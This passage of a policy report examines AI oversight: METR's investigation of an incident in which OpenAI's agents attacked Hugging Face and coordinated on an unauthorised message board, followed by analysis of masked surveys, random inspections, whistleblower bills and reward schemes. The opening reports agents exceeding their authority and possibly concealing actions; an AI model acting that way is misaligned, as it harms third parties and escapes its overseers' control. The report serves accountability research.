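METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what access a developer will grant in practice. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They and the company agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents had concealed their actions. The agreement left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation.

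METR has argued that a thorough investigation needs much more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

| What METR says investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board |
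| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. At first the company gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in a draft report that these were incomplete. OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied almost 1,200 more, some overlapping with the first set.

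METR then tested whether its collection of transcripts was still missing anything important. The agents had coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board, and METR had a separate copy of their posts. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any auditor can use the same method when two sets of records cover the same events, for instance by picking test runs from a log of computing use and asking for the result of each.

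OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. But the two sides had agreed that METR could describe the terms of the investigation, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text says so. One note in the text says that a passage about how the main model was trained and used was removed. Readers can't see what the passage said, but this is better than an omission they couldn't detect.

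METR describes the researchers it spoke to as forthcoming. Several said that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period METR was examining, and OpenAI said something similar in a public presentation. However, METR asked mainly about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data, and the researchers had little reason to hide either. Their openness does not show that they would have been as frank about a manager who had ignored a warning.

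METR is unusually candid in the report about its own incentives. It took no fee, but it needs good relations with AI companies. It says it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An unpaid investigator who depends on the next invitation faces a milder form of the pressure on Gujarat's pollution auditors. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure because investigators would no longer need to be invited.

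### Masked answers

An auditor may want to know how many people know about a problem before asking anyone to describe it. Suppose it asks 100 employees whether they know of a failed safety test that the company left out of its records. A computer keeps every "yes" but changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20 per cent. If the answers leak, an engineer with a "yes" beside her name can say that the computer changed her answer.

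The auditor can still estimate the true share of people who answered "yes", t. If 36 of the 100 stored answers read "yes", then

t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.36

so 0.8t = 0.16, and t is 20 per cent. About 20 people meant "yes", and the computer changed the answers of about 16 others.

In this example, a manager who saw the list could work out that each "yes" had a 56 per cent chance of being real, which is some evidence but not proof. Changing more answers would protect people better but make the estimate less precise.

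Economists call this method hard garbling. In an older technique, randomised response, the person answering does the masking. An employee might roll a die in private and say "yes" whenever it shows a six, whatever the truth. If she is afraid to say "yes", she can ignore the die and say "no". Chassang and Zehnder (2024) point out in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that, in theory, the older technique therefore works no better than asking directly.

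Chassang and Zehnder tested both methods on students in Lausanne, in laboratory games where an informant had reason to fear retaliation. Their published data cover 720 participants in 36 sessions held in 2015. Hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, as the theory predicted. Randomised response worked much better than the theory predicted, but in further sessions, where players could learn from other people's experience, their behaviour moved closer to the predictions. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations cannot rely on randomised response for regular use. Some players also made false accusations, which biased the estimates slightly.

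In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) tested hard garbling by telephoning 2,197 workers at two clothing factories in Bangladesh and randomly varying how they asked about harassment by supervisors. When asked directly, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment and 1.7 per cent sexual harassment. In this early draft of the paper, garbling roughly quadrupled both figures and raised reports of threats, which were more common to begin with, by 56 per cent. A later summary on VoxDev gives slightly different starting rates but also reports a substantial increase. These workers had jobs to lose, so the result is more relevant to AI staff than the laboratory games are. The comparison is limited because an engineer may be unsure whether a test result matters, while a worker knows whether a supervisor hit her.

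Masking can also backfire. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on randomised response, which found that people worried that others would read an innocent answer as a confession. The technique sometimes produced lower estimates than direct questions. Hard garbling could cause similar unease, since an employee with nothing to report may have a "yes" on file. A registered follow-up trial in Bangladesh, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, is designed to compare higher and lower rates of masking.

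### Small teams and telltale visits

Masked answers work badly in small groups. In a team of five where nobody knows of a problem, there is a 67 per cent chance of at least one stored "yes" and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, so an auditor could not tell this team from one where somebody had a problem to report. If all five stored answers were "yes", the manager could also be almost certain that at least one person had really answered "yes", because the computer would produce that result by itself only once in about 3,000 surveys.

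If 20 out of 100 people mean "yes", the estimate will usually fall between 11 and 29 per cent because of chance. The auditor can narrow this range to between 16 and 24 per cent by having the computer pick exactly 20 people in advance and store "yes" for each of them, instead of deciding separately for each person. Boudreau and colleagues used a version of this but warn that it protects people less if the data leak.

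The auditor also learns only a number. Twenty people may all know about the same test, and the auditor still would not know which test it was. Boudreau and colleagues note that an organisation cannot respond severely to such noisy reports. Likewise, an auditor could not accuse a company of withholding information on this evidence, but it could reasonably ask for more logs and interview more people.

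Auditors and regulators can also expose a source by acting on what the source disclosed. If a regulator inspects a company only after receiving a tip, managers can infer from the inspection that somebody talked. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies how to hide this by making some inspections random. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a tip in any quarter, and the regulator inspects after every tip and in 20 per cent of the other quarters. Managers who see an inspector arrive can then infer only a 21 per cent chance that somebody reported them. Stronger protection makes tips less useful to the regulator. The paper shows that a regulator relying on randomised response must choose whom to inspect almost at random from the very first decision, which wastes most of the information in the tips.

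Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could inspect all of them on a fixed schedule, so that an inspection would not suggest that an insider had reported something. But a request for one particular test log would cast suspicion on the few people who knew that the test had failed, so the regulator would do better to ask for every log from that month.

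## Proposed federal protections, rewards and bans on silencing agreements

An American engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful model has to rely on whichever state law covers her. Members of Congress have proposed federal protection that would apply wherever she works. Some researchers also want payments for people who come forward and a ban on contracts that discourage reports.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

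The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, or S. 1792, is the fullest of these proposals. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would forbid employers to punish current or former employees and independent contractors for reporting any of these problems:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
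- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that she is right. She may tell a manager, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. The bill does not list auditors. An engineer might argue that an auditor her company hired works for the company and has authority to investigate, but she could not be sure a court would agree.

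The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Courts have interpreted it for three decades, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Unlike SB 53, the phrase sets no minimum number of deaths. But in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect the phrase to exclude fears about highly speculative harms.

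Bullock and Arnold give an example of what the bill would add. A company's tests show that a model can carry out devastating cyberattacks once a user gets around its safeguards. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to defeat, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold doubt that current law would protect an employee who told the government, because it is unclear whether the company broke any law. Under the bill, the employee could point to the danger and the company's weak response.

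However, Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains the words "appropriately respond." They fear that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to a superficial fix. The bill's reasonable-belief test makes this burden lighter than they suggest, since a whistleblower would keep her protection even if she made an honest and reasonable mistake about the response.

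Timing may be a bigger problem, because when the engineer first tells her manager about the failed test, the company has not yet had a chance to respond. Under a strict reading, the bill might not protect that first conversation unless the test also revealed a security lapse or a violation of federal law. Gitau and colleagues would solve this by deleting the words about the company's response.

The self-employed tester in the earlier example, who feared that a model's help with bomb-making could cause about 20 deaths, would also benefit from the deletion. The bill covers contractors and dangers of that size, while SB 53 covers neither. But her client had followed its own safety framework and could argue that doing so was an appropriate response.

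### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Bullock and Arnold say the bill protects reports only to the government or inside the company, so it would not protect an employee who leaked to a competitor, a newspaper or a campaign group. They are responding to companies' legitimate worry that a disgruntled employee could use a whistleblower law to hand secrets to a competitor.

This limits the risk without removing it, because a member of Congress may have no secure way to store a model's instructions for making a pathogen, and the bill does not create a specialised office to receive them. Whistleblowers can reduce the risk by describing the test first and handing over the details only when an official has arranged a safe way to send them.

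The bill also does not expressly grant whistleblowers immunity from trade-secret lawsuits, and the existing federal immunity covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. If the engineer sent a regulator confidential test logs about a danger that broke no law, her employer could argue that sending them was unlawful and therefore not covered by the bill, which protects "any lawful act" of providing information. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the immunity to every report the bill protects.

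### From complaint to remedy

An employee who suffers retaliation would go through these steps:

1. She complains to the Secretary of Labor under the procedure of an existing aviation whistleblower law. She must show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report.
2. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the delay is not due to her own bad faith, she can sue in a federal court and ask for a jury.
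3. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation that includes her legal costs, and any other suitable remedy.

A whistleblower who misses an early deadline might lose the chance to sue. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as allowing a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the whistleblower learns the key facts, whichever is later, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the aviation law gives people only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department first, and the bill sets no other deadline for that step.

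No employment contract, company policy or exit agreement could waive these rights, and a company could not force an employee into private arbitration before seeking relief. Arbitration matters to auditors and regulators as well as to the employee, because it can keep the facts of a dispute out of public court records.

Bullock and Arnold call the bill minimally burdensome because a company can comply by not retaliating. That is mostly right, but a company that dismissed someone for real misconduct soon after a report might spend years proving its reasons. Gitau and colleagues would increase this burden by adding California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, though the employer could rebut it. An employee who expected to be fired could also file a weak report to gain leverage. The employer would have some defence, because she would still need a reasonable belief in what she reported.

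### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill, according to Tech Policy Press. Senators often attach proposals that might never get a vote alone to this bill because Congress passes one every year. S. 1792 already covered contractors when Grassley introduced it, although Tech Policy Press credits the amendment with adding them.

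Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a broader bill the same month. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes protection for employees and contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law". The draft offers the same double back pay as S. 1792, but the summary does not mention reports of dangers that break no law.

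The draft would add federal AI requirements that companies could violate. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and hire a licensed auditor, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The auditor would judge both whether the framework was adequate and whether the company followed it, so an engineer's evidence of a neglected danger could be relevant even if the framework never mentioned that danger.

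In return, the draft would, for three years, override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Pre-emption would probably remove SB 53's protections, because they apply only to frontier developers. A safety team member in California could then lose protection for reporting a catastrophic danger and gain it only for reporting a violation. General employment laws would survive, including New York's section 740, which covers dangers even when no law is broken, and California's section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal and state law. An insider's protection would therefore depend heavily on where she worked. Adding S. 1792's danger standard to the draft would avoid most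 of this loss.

In July, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists the bill's audits, incident reports and national standards but no whistleblower protection. If Congress took up only this part of the draft, it could create new duties for companies without protecting the people who know when a company breaks them.

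| Proposal | Reports it would protect | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 | Violations of federal law, inadequate responses to danger, and security lapses | Introduced in May 2025 and assigned to a Senate committee |
| Defence bill amendment | Nearly the same | Offered in June 2026; its place in the final bill is uncertain |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
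| FRONTIER Act | None in the published outline | Introduced in July 2026 |

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chair in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley). Other AI bills have also moved slowly. Eleven cleared committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

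The defence bill is further along. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, though Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate had not settled everything. The committee's announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers. The committee describes the text as a product of its June version and the bill the House passed in July, so the negotiators would have to add any amendment that was in neither.

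If any of the four proposals has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, members of the next Congress will have to reintroduce it.

### Contracts that deter people before they speak

Raqda Sayidali, Abra Ganz and Karl Koch argue in Tech Policy Press (August 2026) that the federal proposals neglect three pressures on AI insiders: silencing agreements, testers' dependence on access, and the threat of losing equity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch also helped write the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose, so the criticism and the suggested remedies come from the same campaigners. Readers can check their claims against the text of S. 1792.

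The bill would stop a company from using a contract to defeat a whistleblower's rights, but it would not forbid the company to write such a contract. Even a void clause can deter people from disclosing information, as the specialists GAO interviewed warned. Bullock and Arnold put more weight on the bill's clear statement that such waivers are unenforceable, but that statement would mainly help people who consulted a lawyer.

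SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action to impede someone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can therefore penalise a company for the agreement itself, even if nobody stayed silent because of it.

The agency did this in its first case under the rule, in 2015. KBR, an engineering company, had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without permission from KBR's lawyers. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had stopped from contacting the agency. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording.

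Penalties have since grown. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients, not employees, from approaching the SEC. The GAO's figures show that the agency brought a record number of cases that fiscal year. These cases show that a regulator can enforce such a rule without waiting for a victim. Companies still write clauses that break the rule, however, and the cases don't measure how many extra reports it has produced.

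Gitau and colleagues propose an AI version that would forbid employers from imposing, maintaining, enforcing or threatening to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict a protected report. The test would be how a reasonable employee might read the contract, regardless of what the company's lawyers intended. Because the ban would cover maintaining an agreement, a company would also have to correct old contracts and probably write to former staff, as OpenAI did in May 2024.

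Compliance should cost companies little. A company could keep its ordinary confidentiality terms and add a prominent sentence exempting reports to the government or to managers. It could still sue an employee who sold its model designs to a competitor.

The SEC can open a case over a silencing agreement by itself, whereas S. 1792 relies on an individual to complain of retaliation. An engineer who signs such an agreement and says nothing has lost no pay and may have no claim. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting the Labor Department fine organisations up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. But their proposed fine applies only to violations of the bill's retaliation clause, so Congress would need to put the ban on silencing agreements in that clause or extend the fine to cover it. The department would also need staff to look for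 these agreements, because the people bound by them are the least likely to complain.

### Testers whom the developer does not pay

S. 1792 defines an employer as someone who pays a person "any compensation" for work. METR paid the salaries of the staff who examined OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI paid no fee. The bill would stop METR from punishing those staff for making a report, but it would probably not stop OpenAI from cutting off their access. The criticism in Tech Policy Press is right about this too.

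The case of a volunteer who received free use of a model in return for testing it would be less clear. She might argue that this access was compensation, but even if she won, the main remedy of twice her lost pay would give her nothing, because she had no pay to lose. She would have to rely on the court's power to order another suitable remedy, such as restoring her access.

Gitau and colleagues would cover any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. They point to earlier laws whose coverage expanded in this way. Officials initially read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower rules narrowly, which left many people unprotected. Senators complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the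 rules to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court decided in 2014 that the law also protected employees of a listed company's contractors.

This amendment would protect METR and its staff, but not an academic who has no agreement with the developer and finds a danger in a public model. She would still risk losing her account. Protecting everyone who uses a public model would be much harder, because the company must be able to block people who try to misuse the model.

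A developer might respond to the amendment by inviting fewer testers. It could reasonably worry about having to keep working with an organisation that had leaked a secret. The law could let the developer end a tester's access for a real breach, while requiring it to prove that a protected report was not the reason. A mandatory audit would further reduce the risk of developers cutting back on testers, because they could not choose to have none.

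### Equity and the right to stay in the country

S. 1792 does not mention equity, but it forbids employers from discriminating "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or "post-employment". A court could easily read this as covering the cancellation of vested shares or exclusion from a share sale. The word "post-employment" would especially help someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch accept that a court might take this view, so their complaint is only that the coverage is uncertain.

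There is more uncertainty about compensation. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets an employee recover vested equity, but describe the law on unvested equity as unsettled. In some cases, courts have treated its loss as speculative, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages.

The difference could be large. Anthropic's engineers report median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which $240,000 to $310,000 is not equity. If an engineer was out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $480,000 to $620,000 without equity, or about $1.1 million with it. Neither figure includes shares the engineer had already earned.

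For the engineer who could lose $2 million in shares, a 50% chance of recovering them in court would lower the reporting threshold from $4.64 million to about $3.2 million. A rule that made recovery certain would lower it back to $1.7 million. Gitau and colleagues would name equity in the back-pay clause, and the Tech Policy Press article proposes a sentence making it unlawful to take back equity in retaliation. A good law would include both and also mention access to share sales.

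Money cannot fully compensate foreign staff whose right to live in the United States depends on their employer. Gitau and colleagues want the government to let these workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their case continues, if they can credibly show that retaliation has put their immigration status at risk. Some people might file a complaint mainly to extend their stay, so the proposal requires documentary evidence. Officials would have to decide quickly for honest applicants to benefit.

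### How the SEC pays for information

Legal protection at best restores what a whistleblower had before, but the SEC also offers rewards. Someone who voluntarily gives the agency original information that leads to a successful case can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The US agency that regulates futures and other derivatives runs a similar programme.

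By mid-2025, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average award was about $5 million, though a few very large awards may inflate that figure. Beri and Baker report that in the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and 47 people received awards. That is roughly one award for every 530 tips, but this ratio doesn't measure a good tip's chance of success, because awards often relate to reports from years earlier and a tip can be useful without leading to a large penalty.

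Sorting the tips that a reward programme attracts may take a lot of work. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 people handle the SEC's tips. At the 2024 rate, each would have to handle 500 to 830 a year, or two to three every working day.

Critics say rewards attract false reports. Beri and Baker answer that a false report does little harm to compliance unless it gets an innocent company fined. Suppose a company can gain $10 million by breaking a rule and the fine is $50 million. If the regulator fines 30 per cent of guilty companies and 5 per cent of innocent ones, breaking the rule raises the risk of a fine by 25 percentage points. That adds $12.5 million in expected fines, so the company is better off obeying. If false reports raised the share of innocent companies fined to 15 per cent, breaking the rule would add only $7.5 million in expected fines, and the company would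 be better off breaking it.

Officials may be unable to tell a bad report about AI from a good one. An accountant can check an allegation of fraud against bank records, but two experts may disagree about whether a failed test reveals a danger. A regulator that paid rewards only after confirming a breach would have less reason to worry about made-up reports. True but trivial reports would still take up its time, and they may be the hardest kind to discourage.

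Another objection is that an employee who hopes for a reward will bypass her own company, which could have fixed the problem faster. The SEC tries to prevent this. If she reports internally first and goes to the agency within 120 days, it treats her information as if it had arrived on the day of her internal report, so she keeps her place ahead of any colleague who goes to the agency in the meantime. Reporting internally can also increase her award. Dey and colleagues' study of fraud lawsuits found no fall in internal reporting when rewards rose. An AI programme could copy the 120-day rule, with a shorter period or an exception when a dangerous release is days away.

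### When a share of the fine is too small

A percentage reward works best when fines are large. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30 per cent reward would be $300,000. That is 15 per cent of the engineer's $2 million in shares and less than 1 per cent of the average holding at Anthropic. Under the SEC's rules, she would get nothing from a $1 million fine, because the fine must exceed that amount.

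The table repeats the earlier calculation with different fines, assuming that the regulator collects the fine whenever it acts and pays her 30 per cent of it.

| Fine | Reward | Threshold if retaliation leaves her shares alone | Threshold if retaliation takes her shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.7m | $4.64m |
| $1m | $0.3m | $1.4m | $4.34m |
| $10m | $3m | Below zero | $1.64m |
| $30m | $9m | Below zero | Below zero |

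A threshold below zero means she would report for the money alone. The $30 million fine is what a company could owe for a 30-day violation under the Great American AI Act draft. A regulator might persuade the company to fix the problem without a fine. If that happened three times in four, the prospect of a $10 million fine would lower her threshold by $0.75 million instead of $3 million.

The SEC's percentages may not suit AI. In Yehonatan Givati's model, as Beri and Baker summarise it, the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain from breaking the law and with what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. Both could be unusually large at a frontier developer. A company might get months ahead of its rivals by skipping a safety step, and an engineer who reports it might lose a career that pays far more than most. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying more than 30 per cent,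 unless the fines are large enough that a lower percentage would suffice.

A higher percentage cannot solve the problem if the fine is small, since even the whole $1 million would fall short of the engineer's $1.7 million threshold. Beri and Baker also warn that a reward must be smaller than the fine, or the company and the whistleblower could collude. If breaking a rule cost the company $1 million and earned its employee $1.2 million, they could stage a violation and share the extra $200,000. A small developer might try this, but a well-known one would be unlikely to, since a public violation could cost it far more than the fine.

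Lawmakers could raise the fines, which would also do more to deter the violation itself. But daily fines can give insiders a reason to delay reporting. If a company owes $1 million for each day of a violation, an insider entitled to 30 per cent of the fines gains another $300,000 for each day she waits. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI whistleblower programme would need the same power. The programme could also calculate the reward only from the days before she knew about the violation and a short period afterwards.

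A reward set as a percentage of the fine pays nothing when the company has broken no law, because there is no fine. A fund that made fixed payments could reward reports of lawful dangers, but an official would then have to decide how much each warning was worth, perhaps without any visible harm to measure. It would be simpler to limit the whistleblower's losses by paying her salary and legal costs while officials examine her report. S. 1792 provides neither these payments nor a reward.

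### What a whistleblower office would need

Beri and Baker propose a single office to receive reports from the whole AI industry. They make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection when someone threatens violence.
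5. Accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

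Beri and Baker base their case for rewards mainly on economic models, the SEC's record and a review of experiments. The review found that rewards increase reporting, but that the evidence on whether they weaken moral motives is mixed. The 30 whistleblowers they studied offer less support. Few could have won a reward, and money may have been the only motive for just one of them, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

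The recommendations on training and advice fit what is known about AI staff more closely. AIWI's survey found that staff had doubts about judging risks and about the government's response, and these recommendations address both. An adviser who could discuss the failed test in confidence might help the engineer more than a $300,000 reward. She would also raise fewer false alarms if the adviser could tell her when a result was probably a fluke. The office would need advisers who understood current models, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it was investigating.

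Beri and Baker would consider excluding auditors and others who already have strong reasons to report problems. This makes sense for an auditor whose income does not depend on the developer, but less sense for one who expects to lose a client by reporting bad news, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

They also suggest introducing a programme gradually, because companies might use a very generous one as an excuse to resist audits. Congress could begin with the cheapest and least contested parts: a secure place to report, free advice, and a rule that every confidentiality agreement must say plainly that staff may use both. Rewards could follow once federal law imposed duties concerning AI, with fines large enough to share with people who report violations.
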